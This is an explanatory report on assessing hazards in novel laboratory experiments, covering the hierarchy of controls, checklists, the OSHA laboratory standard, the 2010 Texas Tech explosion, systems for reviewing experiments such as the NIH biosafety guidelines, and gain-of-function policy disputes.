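# Hazard assessment for novel experiments that have no standard procedure

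## What a hazard assessment is and why standard procedures do not cover new experiments

Hazard assessment means identifying what could cause harm in a planned activity, judging how serious each danger is, and choosing protection before anyone starts. Chemical companies have done this formally for more than forty years. A plant runs the same process every day, so its engineers can write down a safe way to do the work and correct it as they learn. But a researcher may run a procedure once, on a compound nobody has made before, and change it the next day. No tested instructions exist for that work, so the people planning it have to judge its dangers themselves.

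For a long time, researchers had little help assessing the hazards of new experiments. In 2010, an explosion at Texas Tech University badly injured a chemistry student. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported on it in *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* (2011). It found no comprehensive guidance on evaluating hazards in research laboratories and asked the American Chemical Society, the main professional body of US chemists, to write some. The society responded with *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015).

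### Hazard, risk and control

The guide defines a hazard as a potential for harm that belongs to a material, a condition or an activity. Benzene, a common solvent, is a hazardous material because it causes cancer in people. High pressure is a hazardous condition, and heating chemicals or working at a larger scale is a hazardous activity. The American Chemical Society notes that people spot hazardous materials and conditions more easily than hazardous activities. This is a problem in research, where the new part of an experiment is often what someone does with ordinary materials.

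Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how severe the harm would be. An unlikely event that could kill someone is therefore a higher risk than an equally unlikely one that would make them ill for a day. One passage in the guide defines risk as probability alone, but the longer definition is better because it distinguishes between these two events. A control is a device, limit or practice that makes harm less likely or less severe.

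Benzene is carcinogenic, and a laboratory can remove that hazard only by removing the benzene. Every other precaution reduces the risk but leaves the hazard unchanged. A chemist who wears gloves, works carefully and handles a small amount in a working fume hood (a ventilated enclosure that draws vapour away) will breathe in or touch little or none of it, so the risk is low.

Benzene is also flammable, and how much protection the work needs depends on the quantity. A few millilitres on the bench provide little fuel, and the society considers it enough to keep the liquid away from heat, handle it with care and clear the area of anything combustible. Filling bottles from a 55-gallon drum makes a fire both more likely and more destructive, so the work also needs stronger ventilation, spark protection, electrical grounding, spill measures, skin and respiratory protection, and extra training. Researchers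 can learn from a label that benzene is flammable and carcinogenic, but the risk depends on the experiment, and nobody has yet worked out the risk of a new one.

Safety specialists rank controls in an order that they call the hierarchy of controls, and they consider them from the top down:

1. Elimination: leave out the dangerous material or step, or substitute a safer one.
2. Engineering controls: equipment that separates people from the hazard, such as a fume hood, a splash shield or a sealed glove box.
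3. Administrative controls: training, written procedures, and limits on who may do the work.
4. Personal protective equipment: gloves, goggles, flame-resistant coats, respirators.

The controls are ranked by reliability. The Chemical Safety Board puts protective equipment at the bottom because it works only if each person picks the right kind and wears it every time. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets US workplace safety rules, divides the controls a little differently. Its *Occupational Exposure to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories (Non-Mandatory Appendix); Technical Amendment* (2013) puts work practices on a separate level, but it has the same premise that the best control removes the hazard from the workplace. The design of an experiment that nobody has run is still open, so changing a solvent or halving a quantity to reduce a hazard takes little effort.

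### The cycle of an assessment

A hazard assessment is a cycle of six steps: define the work, find the hazards, judge the risks, choose the controls, do the work, and learn from it. In one of the American Chemical Society's worked examples, a laboratory worker wants to use carbon monoxide for a new process inside a fume hood.

The society observes that people often skip defining the work, a step that sounds trivial. Some institutions assess all the work in one room together and add a separate assessment for the most dangerous tasks. Others assess each person's work or each protocol separately. Any of these approaches can work, as long as the assessments together leave nothing out. In the carbon monoxide case, the scope must include the reaction, the storage and transport of the gas cylinder, and the person doing the work, a fairly new graduate student with limited English who has not run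 the experiment before.

The gas is poisonous, burns very easily and comes in a cylinder under pressure. To judge the risks, the worker asks what is most likely to go wrong and what the worst outcome would be, even if it is unlikely. A fire or explosion would most likely start with a leak near a spark. A small failure could become a large one if a student misunderstands a safety instruction or cannot call for help.

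The worker then chooses controls, starting at the top of the hierarchy by checking whether a less dangerous gas or a nonflammable mixture would work. If neither would, the worker orders the smallest amount needed, with a flow restrictor in the cylinder valve if the process needs only a low flow. The worker fits a shut-off valve at the point of use, tests the connections for leaks and keeps power outlets outside the hood. The worker also wears a flame-resistant coat and does not work alone, tired or in a hurry. Before the real experiment, the worker does a practice run with harmless materials or on a smaller scale.

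During the experiment, anyone who encounters something unexpected pauses and checks whether the assessment still holds. Afterwards, the group asks whether any unlisted hazards appeared and whether each control worked as expected. They also look for near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The group uses these findings in the next assessment, which is why the society describes the process as continuous.

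OSHA offers a shorter version for everyday use, with five questions: What are the hazards? What is the worst that could happen? How can the laboratory prevent that? How can the laboratory protect people? What will they do if something goes wrong anyway?

### What procedures and checklists can do

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a set of written steps for doing a known task correctly and safely each time. Laboratories mostly write SOPs for repeated work with known hazards, where a missed step could injure someone. A checklist is a shorter aid that helps make up for lapses of memory and attention. According to the American Chemical Society, checklists are the assessment method that researchers and safety staff use most.

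The society takes its model of a good checklist from medicine. The physician Peter Pronovost wrote one to prevent infections when staff place lines into intensive-care patients. It had five critical steps, and the hospital's managers authorized nurses to stop the procedure if anyone missed one. The task was well defined and the precautions were known, so the remaining problem was getting busy people to take all of them every time, and a short list works very well for that.

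Writing an SOP or a checklist of this kind requires knowing the task well enough to identify the steps where things go wrong. Most of that knowledge comes from past runs, which a first-time experiment doesn't have. The writer also can't list a hazard they have never met or imagined. The society calls the checklist a "finite" tool and says the usual pitfall is that people answer the questions in front of them and look no further. Yes-or-no answers also omit scale. "Flammable liquid present: yes" is true of both a few millilitres of benzene and a drum of it.

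A completed form can also mislead a supervisor, because it looks the same whether or not the person who signed it thought carefully about the hazards. The society tells users to treat its own planning table as a model, not as a questionnaire to fill in. Years of following procedures may weaken the habit of judging hazards. Hill and Finster, in a 2010 textbook that the Chemical Safety Board quotes, point out that undergraduates run experiments for which someone else has already worked out the safety, so "students get trained not to think as much about safety". Some of those students go on to do research, where no one has assessed the hazards for them beforehand.

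Standard procedures are still useful for new experiments, because researchers build most of them out of old operations such as weighing a powder, heating a flask or connecting a gas cylinder. A laboratory with sound procedures for these operations does not have to rethink them every time, so its researchers can concentrate on what is new. OSHA advises laboratories to adopt specific guidelines for the chemicals they use often. The National Research Council's *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011), a widely used US handbook, says that a laboratory's standard operating procedures for particular substances, where they exist, may be enough as the main source for planning an experiment.

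Combining routine operations can create a hazard that neither has alone. The American Chemical Society gives the example of someone letting nitrogen back into an ultrahigh-vacuum system. Filling a vessel with nitrogen, an inert gas, is routine, and so is running a vacuum chamber. The chamber's windows hold well against air pressing in from outside, but a moderate pressure from inside could blow one out and severely injure anyone standing in front of it. A procedure for either operation alone could easily miss this hazard.

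For this reason, in the most thorough of the society's methods, the worker writes the SOP last. The worker first examines each step separately, then the steps in combination, and then asks again what could go wrong if the first set of precautions fails. This takes time, and the society advises beginners to practise on simpler methods and to have a supervisor review the result. It also tells researchers to prepare for the possibility that they have still missed something.

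### Which methods industry uses for research

Chemical engineers have their own view of which tools suit which stage of work. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, publishes a 550-page handbook on evaluating hazards, and the Chemical Safety Board reprinted a shortened chart from it. The chart matches seven methods to seven kinds of industrial activity. Three of those activities show how the advice changes as a process matures:

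| Method | Research and development | Pilot plant | Routine operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review | Not recommended | Not recommended | Recommended |
| Checklist | Not recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Relative ranking | Recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Preliminary hazard analysis | Recommended | Recommended | Not recommended |
| What-if analysis | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
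| What-if analysis with checklist | Not recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| HazOp | Not recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

Relative ranking compares several options by how dangerous they are, and preliminary hazard analysis is an early, broad survey of the main dangers. What-if analysis is structured brainstorming about what could go wrong at each step. All three can start from a rough plan. A hazard and operability study (HazOp) needs a settled design, because a team combines guide words such as "more" or "no" with each process variable to find deviations from that design. An experiment that changes every week doesn't have one, which is probably why HazOp is first recommended at the pilot plant stage. What-if analysis is the only method recommended for all seven activities.

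The chart is about industrial research, and the Board cautioned that industrial guidelines may need modification before they fit a university laboratory. The American Chemical Society did not follow the chart exactly. Its five methods include a version of HazOp and checklists. One broad kind of checklist, for new or undefined tasks, is used to identify whether the work will involve, for example, explosive or acutely toxic materials, and so where a closer look is necessary. The two positions are compatible if checklists have a limited role. A checklist is useful for confirming on the day that the fume hood works and the shut-off valve is within reach, but it is a poor way to discover how a new reaction might fail.

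### The US laboratory standard

US regulators recognised the difference between plants and laboratories twenty years before the Texas Tech explosion, though only for hazards to health. OSHA had been issuing rules on exposure to toxic substances since the early 1970s, but wrote them with factories in mind. OSHA's *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements* (2008) contrasts industrial workers, who are typically exposed to large quantities of a few toxic substances in a repeated process, with laboratory workers, who use small quantities of many chemicals in procedures they repeat only occasionally.

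OSHA responded with a separate standard, *Occupational Exposures to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories; Chemical Hygiene Plan* (1990). Laboratories still had to keep exposures at or below the legal limits, but each employer could decide how by writing and carrying out its own Chemical Hygiene Plan. Employers had until 31 January 1991 to finish the plan and begin following it. According to FindLaw's text of the rule, current to January 2025, the plan must include SOPs for work with hazardous chemicals, criteria for choosing controls, and the circumstances in which an operation needs approval in advance. For novel chemistry, the rule requires the employer to assume that a by-product of unknown composition is hazardous.

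This flexibility suits research, but laboratory staff have to do most of the thinking themselves. The National Research Council found that most plans give only general procedures for handling chemicals, so anyone planning an experiment has to look elsewhere for the properties of the substances involved.

The standard also has a gap in its coverage of explosions and other physical hazards. Its definition of a "hazardous chemical" covers substances that damage health, such as poisons, carcinogens and corrosives, and gases that suffocate by displacing oxygen. It classes explosives, flammable liquids and compressed gases separately, as physical hazards. Employers must cover physical hazards in training, but the Chemical Safety Board found no requirement in the standard to evaluate or reduce them.

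OSHA had set out to replace a body of exposure rules, and it recognised in 1990 that the plans would not address every laboratory hazard. It believed that training and its other safety regulations would protect people from the rest. In a 2008 statement, it also credited laboratory workers with a thorough understanding of the chemicals they handle. That is reasonable for a chemist working with acetone, but nobody has a thorough understanding of a compound first made last week.

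The gap also affected laboratories that the standard does not bind. Texas had not extended workplace safety law to public employees, so Texas Tech did not have to follow the standard, but the university based its own plan on it, and the Board saw other public universities doing the same. After the explosion, the Board asked OSHA to publish a bulletin on the need to control physical hazards. OSHA instead revised the standard's appendix, arguing that this would have a much greater impact, and the Board accepted this in September 2013, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. The appendix now advises laboratories to evaluate explosive, flammable and reactive hazards before work begins, but this advice is not mandatory, and the binding definition still omits physical hazards. A laboratory can therefore satisfy the standard's rules for its Chemical Hygiene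 Plan without assessing whether a new compound might explode.

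## The 2010 Texas Tech explosion and what the investigators found

Texas Tech had a Chemical Hygiene Plan of this kind in October 2008, when it joined a research programme on explosives called ALERT (Awareness and Localization of Explosives-Related Threats). The US Department of Homeland Security funded the programme, and Northeastern University passed part of the money to Texas Tech. Two research groups there made and tested new energetic materials, compounds that release a lot of heat when they react and may explode. The aim was to help other researchers detect such materials. Two professors were the principal investigators (PIs), in charge of the project and the people working on it.

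The student who lost part of his hand was in his fifth year of graduate school. He had joined the project about a year before the accident and had never worked with energetic materials. He read the literature on similar compounds, but nobody trained him to handle them.

The PIs wanted nobody to make more than 100 milligrams (mg) of a compound at a time. They told some students this and assumed that senior students would tell newer ones. None of the students the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) interviewed knew of a strict 100 mg limit. They believed they should make "very small amounts", which to them meant 200 to 300 mg. The board's press release, *CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory Accident* (2011), says instead that "few" students believed in a strict limit. *Texas Tech Lessons* (Kemsley, 2010), which drew on university and police records, reported that one PI had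 assumed the students were making 50 to 100 mg and had never checked. The PIs had chosen a control but had no way of finding out that the students didn't know about it.

### The decision to make about 10 grams

In December 2009, the student and a first-year student he was training began making a derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate in batches of 50 to 300 mg. They needed to measure how it responded to heat and impact. The laboratory's protocols recommended 2 mg for one heating test and 10 mg for another. The impact test, in which a hammer drops onto the sample, required several drops from different heights, each using 15 to 20 mg. The students expected to need several batches and worried that the batches might differ, so they decided to make a single batch of about 10 grams, roughly 100 times the PIs' limit.

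The students reasonably wanted one uniform sample for every test, but they had not defined the work well enough to know how much they needed. Ten hammer drops at 20 mg each use only 200 mg, and the heating tests add little. According to the police report that Kemsley obtained, 50 to 100 mg is normally enough to characterise a compound fully. The first-year student took half of the large batch for solubility studies, but the lead PI told police there was "no logical reason" to use 10 grams for bench tests.

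The students did not ask the PIs before scaling up, and no written rule in the laboratory, the department or the university required them to. They could also change temperatures and make what they considered small increases in quantity without permission. The PIs held weekly group meetings, but these focused on results. In practice, a PI heard about a dangerous change only if a student recognised the danger and asked for advice.

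University records suggest the scale-up may have been more gradual than the Chemical Safety Board described. Another researcher told the university's investigators that the senior student had begun making batches of 1 to 3 grams in June 2009 and later made 5-gram batches. The researcher objected, but the student replied that things were "just fine", and the researcher apparently did not tell either PI. If this account is right, several months without an accident may have made 10 grams seem like a small step. Charles Wight, a chemist at the University of Utah who read the records for Kemsley, thought the students had become complacent for that reason.

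The students knew that the compound could explode. They had found that small amounts did not ignite or explode on impact when wet with water or the solvent hexane, and they assumed the same would be true of the larger batch. Nobody tested or formally evaluated this assumption. In a hazard assessment, someone would have judged the risk by what would happen if the wetting failed. Even if it failed very rarely, a few grams exploding in a person's hands would cause a severe injury.

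### The explosion on 7 January 2010

The large batch came out lumpy, and the senior student thought his tests needed particles of uniform size. He put about half of it, some 5 grams, into a mortar, added hexane and gently pressed the lumps with a pestle. He worked at an open bench in the middle of the laboratory. Texas Tech University's *TTU Action Plan in Response to U.S. Chemical Safety Board Recommendations* notes that he was outside a fume hood and had no blast shield. According to Kemsley, the laboratory did not own one.

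The lumps were a reason to pause and reassess. Keith Butler, chief chemist at the ammunition manufacturer American Ordnance, told Kemsley that they might have contained impurities that appear only in larger batches, or a more dangerous crystal form of the compound. He would have separated the lumps and tested them. Nobody can now check either possibility, because the explosion and the bomb squad's clean-up destroyed the material.

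The student wore goggles while he broke up the lumps, then took them off when he had finished and walked away. He came back and stirred the compound "one more time" without putting them back on, and it detonated. He lost three fingers of his left hand, burned his hands and face, and suffered a perforated eye. The other student was unhurt.

Students in the laboratory decided for themselves when to wear goggles, based on how dangerous a task seemed. Several relied on ordinary prescription glasses, and the PIs made similar choices. Goggles might have saved the student's eye but could not have protected his hands, whereas a much smaller batch would have reduced the danger to both.

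The figures of 10 grams and 5 grams are estimates, because nobody weighed the product. The students' notebooks had no dates and did not always give quantities, so the Chemical Safety Board had to reconstruct events mainly from interviews. The identity of the compound is also slightly uncertain. The injured student told the university's investigators that it contained cobalt, while his colleague said nickel, which fits the purple colour in his notes.

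### Two earlier near misses

The same research groups had two near misses about three years earlier. In one, a student's reaction began giving off nitrogen with loud bangs. Another student suggested taking it out of its ice bath, which made the banging worse, and the frightened student fled. The group concluded that a student should stay nearby to inform emergency responders. The Chemical Safety Board thought there was more to learn, because nobody had evaluated the reaction's hazards beforehand or planned for the worst case, and the student had turned to a peer for advice.

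In the other near miss, a student confused units of measurement and made 30 grams of a known energetic material. The PI found out at a group meeting, when he asked how much the student had made, and immediately divided the material into smaller, less hazardous portions. Nobody reported the event outside the research groups. In its webinar, the Chemical Safety Board listed questions that reviewers could have asked, including how long the student had kept the material before reporting it, whether a written procedure would have prevented the mistake, and whether only luck had kept the 30 grams from detonating.

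The Board concluded that written procedures about the dangers of scale-up, repeated to each new member of the group, might have made the 2010 explosion less likely. Writing them down matters because the student injured in 2010 had been at that meeting, had watched a PI react to 30 grams of explosive, and still later made about 10 grams himself. Telling more people about the near miss might not have been enough without a firm limit and a rule about whom to ask.

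### Why nobody above the students intervened

Taylor Eighmy, the university's vice president for research, told Kemsley that the student had been careless, but that the university's safety culture had also been weak. The Chemical Safety Board focused on the organisation, using the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an organisation has several layers of defence, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Correcting a university's rules can prevent more kinds of accident than correcting one student's behaviour, which might prevent a repeat of the same accident.

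Texas Tech's Chemical Hygiene Plan required PIs to determine the hazards of any new chemical made in their laboratories. The university did not train them to do this, explain what a determination should include, or check that anyone had made one. The two PIs knew about the plan but had not read all of it. The plan's requirements for written procedures and advance approval did not cover explosives, in line with the gap in the US laboratory standard.

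Safety staff inspected the department's 118 laboratories and frequently found violations, which they reported to the PI and the department chair, but often nobody corrected them. Some PIs thought the staff were "building a case" against them, and said they could not "babysit" their students. Casadonte, who chaired the chemistry department at the time, recalled in *Changing A Culture* (2016) that inspections had become sporadic after 2003 because faculty, staff and students resisted them, and that the chemical safety committee, made up mostly of faculty without tenure, had never met.

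The safety office saw itself as a consultant and, according to the Chemical Safety Board, had no authority to close a laboratory. But six months after the explosion, Young (2010) wrote in *Report of the Working Group on Laboratory Safety* that the office could close a laboratory that posed an immediate risk to "life or limb". Either the rule had changed by then or people at the university understood it differently. The office was part of the facilities department and reported to the vice president for administration and finance. It had no direct line to the provost or the vice president for research, who could influence the faculty. The department chair had authority over the PIs, but he was also a PI, which created a possible conflict of interest.

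The funder also missed an opportunity. The ALERT agreements required advance approval for research on human subjects, laboratory animals and recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). For work with explosives, they included only a general condition that made the university responsible for its researchers' safety.

### The limits set after the explosion

After the accident, all the ALERT universities voluntarily stopped laboratory work on energetic materials. The stoppage lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere, while the laboratories wrote procedures and outside experts audited them. Three of those experts visited Texas Tech on 25 May 2010. ALERT (2010) reported that the students running the experiments had written the procedures, and that one student showed a good understanding of the hazards when he described his procedure.

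The students told the visitors that their first safety course had been too long and mostly irrelevant to their work. They also discussed whether to use a plastic or steel spatula, and the experts had no easy answer. Plastic does not cause friction but can carry a static charge, while steel does not carry the charge but can cause enough friction to ignite some compounds.

The experts recommended that nobody in the programme make more than 500 mg in a single synthesis. According to the Chemical Safety Board, they took this figure from US Navy guidelines, which treat 500 mg as enough to cause a temporary injury but not a permanent one. The Texas Tech PIs would not accept even a temporary injury, so they set their limit at 50 mg. According to ALERT, this lower limit applied to initial syntheses. The university's institutional biosafety committee, which reviews certain biological experiments,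 recorded the decision and began reviewing work with explosives as well.

Both limits are based on how badly an explosion would hurt someone, so they still protect people if a precaution such as wetting fails. Other laboratories set different limits. A former Los Alamos chemist told Kemsley that he could make no more than 500 mg there, in a dedicated facility with blast shields, while Wight's group at Utah limited sensitive explosives to 10 mg. The right amount depends on the compound and the protection around it.

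The PIs' original limit of 100 mg was one-fifth of the programme's new limit. If the students had known about the original limit and kept to it, they would not have had several grams in a mortar. A written limit that somebody checks is therefore probably more valuable than a lower one that students hear about second-hand.

Texas Tech also moved its safety office under the vice president for research, who controls internal research funds and enforces research policy. This gave the safety staff a superior who could pressure PIs, but it did not solve the staff shortage. Russell and Robertson (2011), in *External Peer Review Report*, found two people covering more than 600 laboratories. They thought the university's biggest hurdle was winning the support of faculty, staff and students. Texas Tech University (2011) reported hiring a third chemical safety officer that August.

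The Department of Homeland Security added a safety condition to its 2011 agreements with all its university research centres. Universities had to identify research hazards, have faculty oversee student researchers and let independent experts review their safety protocols.

### The recommendations and what became of them

The Chemical Safety Board published its report in October 2011 with four recommendations. Two were its requests to OSHA and the American Chemical Society. In the other two, the board asked Texas Tech to cover physical hazards in its Chemical Hygiene Plan, verify that people followed the plan, and create a reporting system for incidents and near misses, with one official responsible for corrections.

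The Chemical Safety Board found that the National Research Council's handbook contained questions about physical hazards but no recommended methods for evaluating them. It asked the American Chemical Society for such methods, partly because the society's chemists had helped persuade OSHA in the 1980s to write separate rules for laboratories. The society set up a task force that was led by Kimberly Jeskie of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and included Casadonte. Gmurczyk explained in *Hazard Assessment Report* that the society released a draft of its guide in 2013 so that people could start using the methods before the final version. In August 2015, the Board closed its recommendation as "Exceeds Recommended Action", citing the guide's thoroughness and a companion publication on safety culture.

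Texas Tech made slower progress. On 14 October 2011, five days before the Board published its report, gas pressure burst a sealed bottle of waste acid, according to Martin's *Incident Report Chemistry 332*. Martin's *Incident Report Nanotechnology 121* records that another bottle burst the same way in a different building thirteen days after the first. In May 2012, the Board judged the university's plans acceptable but kept both recommendations open.

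The university then stopped communicating with the Board. Texas Tech University's *Report on Laboratory Safety* (2014) explains that the vice president who handled the correspondence had left and nobody knew who had taken over the task. The university's internal auditors also found that the near-miss system was unfinished, that safety staff had not inspected some laboratories for more than 18 months, and that some PIs had refused eyewash stations. Four years after the explosion, safety staff now reported to the vice president for research but still saw enforcement as a job for departments and colleges.

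By then the university had revised its Chemical Hygiene Plan, with a section on physical hazards and potentially energetic materials, and required training and an assessment on it. Later in 2014 it launched an online system for reporting near misses anonymously and made an assistant vice president responsible for ensuring that problems were corrected. The Chemical Safety Board closed both recommendations on 1 June 2015 as "Acceptable Action", citing the updated plan and training programme for the first and the reporting system for the second. These decisions confirm that Texas Tech had put the measures in place, but they are weak evidence that researchers were following them.

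Casadonte also describes a later explosion in which a vial burst in a research laboratory and cut a student's hand. The student was working in a fume hood and wearing goggles, a lab coat and gloves, and the PI and safety staff could identify the chemical at once from an electronic notebook. The student was not making an energetic material and was following a published procedure.

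## Deciding which experiments need a review and who carries it out

No rule required the Texas Tech students to consult anyone before they scaled up. A laboratory that wants such a rule has to decide which experiments need a review and who will review them. Every new experiment needs a hazard assessment, even if the assessment is only ten minutes spent thinking through the steps. In a review, someone else examines that assessment and can ask for changes or, in some systems, refuse permission.

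If a laboratory reviewed every experiment, researchers who change their procedures daily would spend much of their time waiting, and reviewers who read hundreds of harmless proposals would probably start approving them without much thought. The reviews would also add to the paperwork researchers already have. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), a study of safety in university chemistry, cites a 2007 survey in which US faculty with federal grants spent 42 percent of their time on administrative requirements. The council warned that some current practices may lead faculty and students to see safety measures as "bureaucratic annoyances".

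Letting researchers decide whether their own experiments need a review is faster, and they know the planned work best. But they can miss an unfamiliar hazard, a problem the American Chemical Society calls "unconscious incompetence", and then see no reason to ask for a review. According to the National Research Council, even experienced students may not know how the risk changes when they alter one important parameter, or realise that a process they have used without an accident was dangerous.

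### Ways of sorting experiments

Most systems therefore send only some experiments to review. The simplest way to pick them is with a fixed trigger, a condition that requires a review whatever the researcher thinks of the risk. The American Chemical Society suggests thresholds for activities such as scaling up energetic materials, aligning lasers and using engineered nanomaterials. It advises laboratories to make sure everyone understands the thresholds and knows who can authorise work above them.

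A quantity limit is the easiest trigger to apply. A student can compare a planned batch size with the limit without having to recognise a hazard, and a supervisor can check the notebook afterwards. But a limit that suits one compound may be far too high for another, and people can make several small batches and combine them.

Laboratories can also require a review for any new material, which works well where new materials are rare. A group that makes new compounds every week would have to review nearly everything, so it needs a further condition, such as a quantity or a class of hazard. This rule also misses new activities with familiar materials, such as letting nitrogen into a vacuum chamber.

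Another trigger for review is whether a single human error could injure someone. This covers activities as well as materials, and it applies even if the error is unlikely. The mix-up of units at Texas Tech is an example. However, someone has to think of the error first, so this trigger depends on the judgement that fixed triggers are supposed to replace. The laboratory also has to specify how severe the injury must be, because otherwise every task with a scalpel would need a review.

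Hazard levels classify whole laboratories rather than single experiments. The American Chemical Society describes four chemical safety levels. Level 1 covers rooms with minimal chemical hazards, such as school teaching laboratories, and level 4 covers work with explosives or frequent use of larger quantities of chemicals that ignite in air. A level 3 laboratory may hold limited amounts of very hazardous substances, such as cyanides, if the safety staff approve. Levels take little effort to use because staff assign them once and everyone in the room knows what to expect. But they describe a room's usual work, and the society says they have limitations for complex, high-hazard or first-time tasks, for which it suggests a separate what-if analysis.

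In a system of self-declaration, researchers answer questions about their own work, and someone checks a sample of the answers. This lets a few reviewers cover many projects. The chance of a check discourages people from answering carelessly or dishonestly, but it does much less to prevent honest mistakes, because a researcher who doesn't recognize a hazard will sincerely answer "no". If the reviewers check a random quarter of the "no" answers, they will on average miss three-quarters of the wrong ones.

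A laboratory can cover some of these gaps by combining a few fixed triggers for the dangers it knows about with a declaration in which "I don't know" counts as "yes". The declaration matters most for novel work, where a truthful researcher will often have to answer "I don't know".

### What each reviewer can see

The researcher knows what will happen at the bench, including the shortcuts and awkward steps that a written plan leaves out, but also wants the result. One student told the National Research Council that "time is thesis," meaning that the more students produce, the sooner they graduate.

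Peers know the techniques and can ask basic questions without much formality. The American Chemical Society recommends inviting researchers from outside the project to observe and ask questions, which helps because members of one group tend to share habits. Peers usually have no power to stop an experiment, though, so a worried peer needs to know whom to tell. At Texas Tech, one researcher's objection to the larger batches reportedly changed nothing.

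The PI usually has the expertise to judge an experiment and the authority to refuse it. The American Chemical Society considers the PI best able to say what counts as a hazard in a particular experiment. But PIs are under pressure to publish and win grants, and they may rarely see the work being done. The National Research Council describes research groups as "fiefdoms" in which leaders have great autonomy and students depend on them for money and a degree. Those students may keep their doubts to themselves. If the PI is the only reviewer, nobody else examines the PI's own ideas.

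Safety staff know the regulations, the available controls and the accidents at other laboratories, and they have little stake in the experiment's result. But they may not understand the science well enough to predict how a new reaction could fail. The National Research Council found that safety officers at many institutions had too many laboratories and too many kinds of work to monitor.

An outside panel can bring together several kinds of expertise and is the most independent reviewer. It is also the slowest, and it mostly sees what the applicant has written down, so it can't question a step that the applicant left out as routine.

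For work above a trigger, it is safer to require approval from at least one person who is outside the group and does not benefit from the result. That person's power to refuse matters as much as their expertise, because a reviewer who can only advise depends on the PI's agreement. The American Chemical Society asks each department to set expectations about who can authorise an experiment but does not say who that should be, and universities often leave it to the PI. The National Research Council compares PIs to small business owners and university leaders to mayors, who rely on inspections, fines and occasional closures and do not tell each owner how to work. Under that arrangement, someone outside the group may see a dangerous experiment only after it has begun.

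### How the NIH grades biological experiments

Biology has the most developed system of this kind. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines on recombinant DNA nearly fifty years ago. The guidelines now cover recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, the molecules that carry genetic information. An institution that receives NIH money for research on these molecules must apply the guidelines to all its research of this type, including projects with other funding.

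NIH sorts experiments into six classes, each with its own level of approval:

| Example of work in the class | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe a drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control | The NIH director and the institution's biosafety committee |
| Working with genes for the most lethal toxins | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the committee |
| Transferring genetic material into human participants | The committee, as well as any other authority whose permission the law or institution requires |
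| Modifying microbes that cause disease, or growing more than 10 litres of culture | The committee |
| Modifying harmless bacteria | Nobody in advance; the researcher notifies the committee when starting, and it reviews the work afterwards |
| Work that NIH has found to pose no significant risk | Nobody |

The 10-litre limit is a fixed trigger for review, but the guidelines also sort organisms into four risk groups by hazard. For the highest class of experiment, NIH must publish the proposal and allow at least 15 days for public comment. This much scrutiny is practical because few experiments need it.

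The institutional biosafety committee does most of the reviewing. NIH (2024) requires it to have at least five members, who together have the expertise to judge the research. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. NIH also recommends including someone from the laboratory's technical staff. Members cannot take part in approving a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in.

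The committee independently assesses the containment an experiment needs, meaning the equipment, practices and facilities that keep an organism inside the laboratory. It also checks the procedures and the training of the people involved. Researchers cannot start work in the upper four classes without its approval. Afterwards it reviews the research periodically, adopts plans for spills and reports serious problems to NIH within 30 days. The committee can require more protection than NIH does, but it usually needs NIH's permission to accept less.

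The system deals less well with experiments that its designers did not foresee. An experiment that falls within the guidelines but matches none of the other classes goes into the class that requires only notification. If the guidelines do not explicitly cover an experiment, the committee can't authorise it until NIH has set the containment, but this safeguard works only if someone notices that the experiment is unusual. NIH admits that its guidelines "will never be complete or final" and calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process".

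The guidelines also sort research by technique. They apply to work with a modified harmless bacterium but not to work with a dangerous unmodified one, although other federal rules cover some of that work. In August 2026, NIH proposed to replace the guidelines. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) covers research with all biohazards that may threaten human health, including natural pathogens and toxins.

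The draft has three levels of approval. Both NIH and the committee must approve the riskiest or most uncertain work, the full committee must approve most other work, and one member or a small subgroup can approve lower-risk work. The current guidelines do not allow a committee to delegate its reviews in this way (NIH, 2026). Delegation should save time, but some work that now needs only notification, such as modifying harmless bacteria, would need a member's approval before it starts.

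The most useful change for novel experiments in the proposed policy is that research on a new or emerging agent would go to NIH, the top level of review, whenever the standard US biosafety handbook gives no risk group or minimum containment for it. A chemistry department could adopt the same rule by requiring review of any experiment that has no established safety guidance. Public comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

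### The Boston University dispute

Even after a committee approves an experiment, others may think it needed more review. In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a chimeric coronavirus, a hybrid of two variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. But the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that had funded some of the team's research, had not known about the experiment. Emily Erbelding, an official there, told the news site STAT that the team had not made its plans clear in its grant application or progress reports, and that the institute would have wanted to discuss them first.

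At the time, the US health department had a separate review for research it funded that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The university said it had paid for the experiments itself and that federal money had only helped develop the tools. It also said the work had not made the virus more dangerous, because the hybrid killed fewer mice than the original strain. Critics pointed out that it killed more mice than Omicron, the milder of the two variants.

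Both comparisons were correct, so the answer depended on which variant the reviewers used as the baseline. The mouse results also came too late to help decide whether the experiment needed a review, because someone had to decide that before the work began. A rule about "enhancing" a pathogen has to specify the comparison and what researchers could reasonably expect beforehand. A rule that depends on funding has to specify whether money for shared tools counts. The local committee could judge whether the laboratory would contain the virus, but its approval could not settle whether the experiment was worth the risk, which was the funder's question.

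### The 2025 executive order and the policy that followed

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) on "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful. The order suspended federally funded work that might fit this description and called for a replacement for the government's new policy on such research. That policy was due to take effect the next day, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

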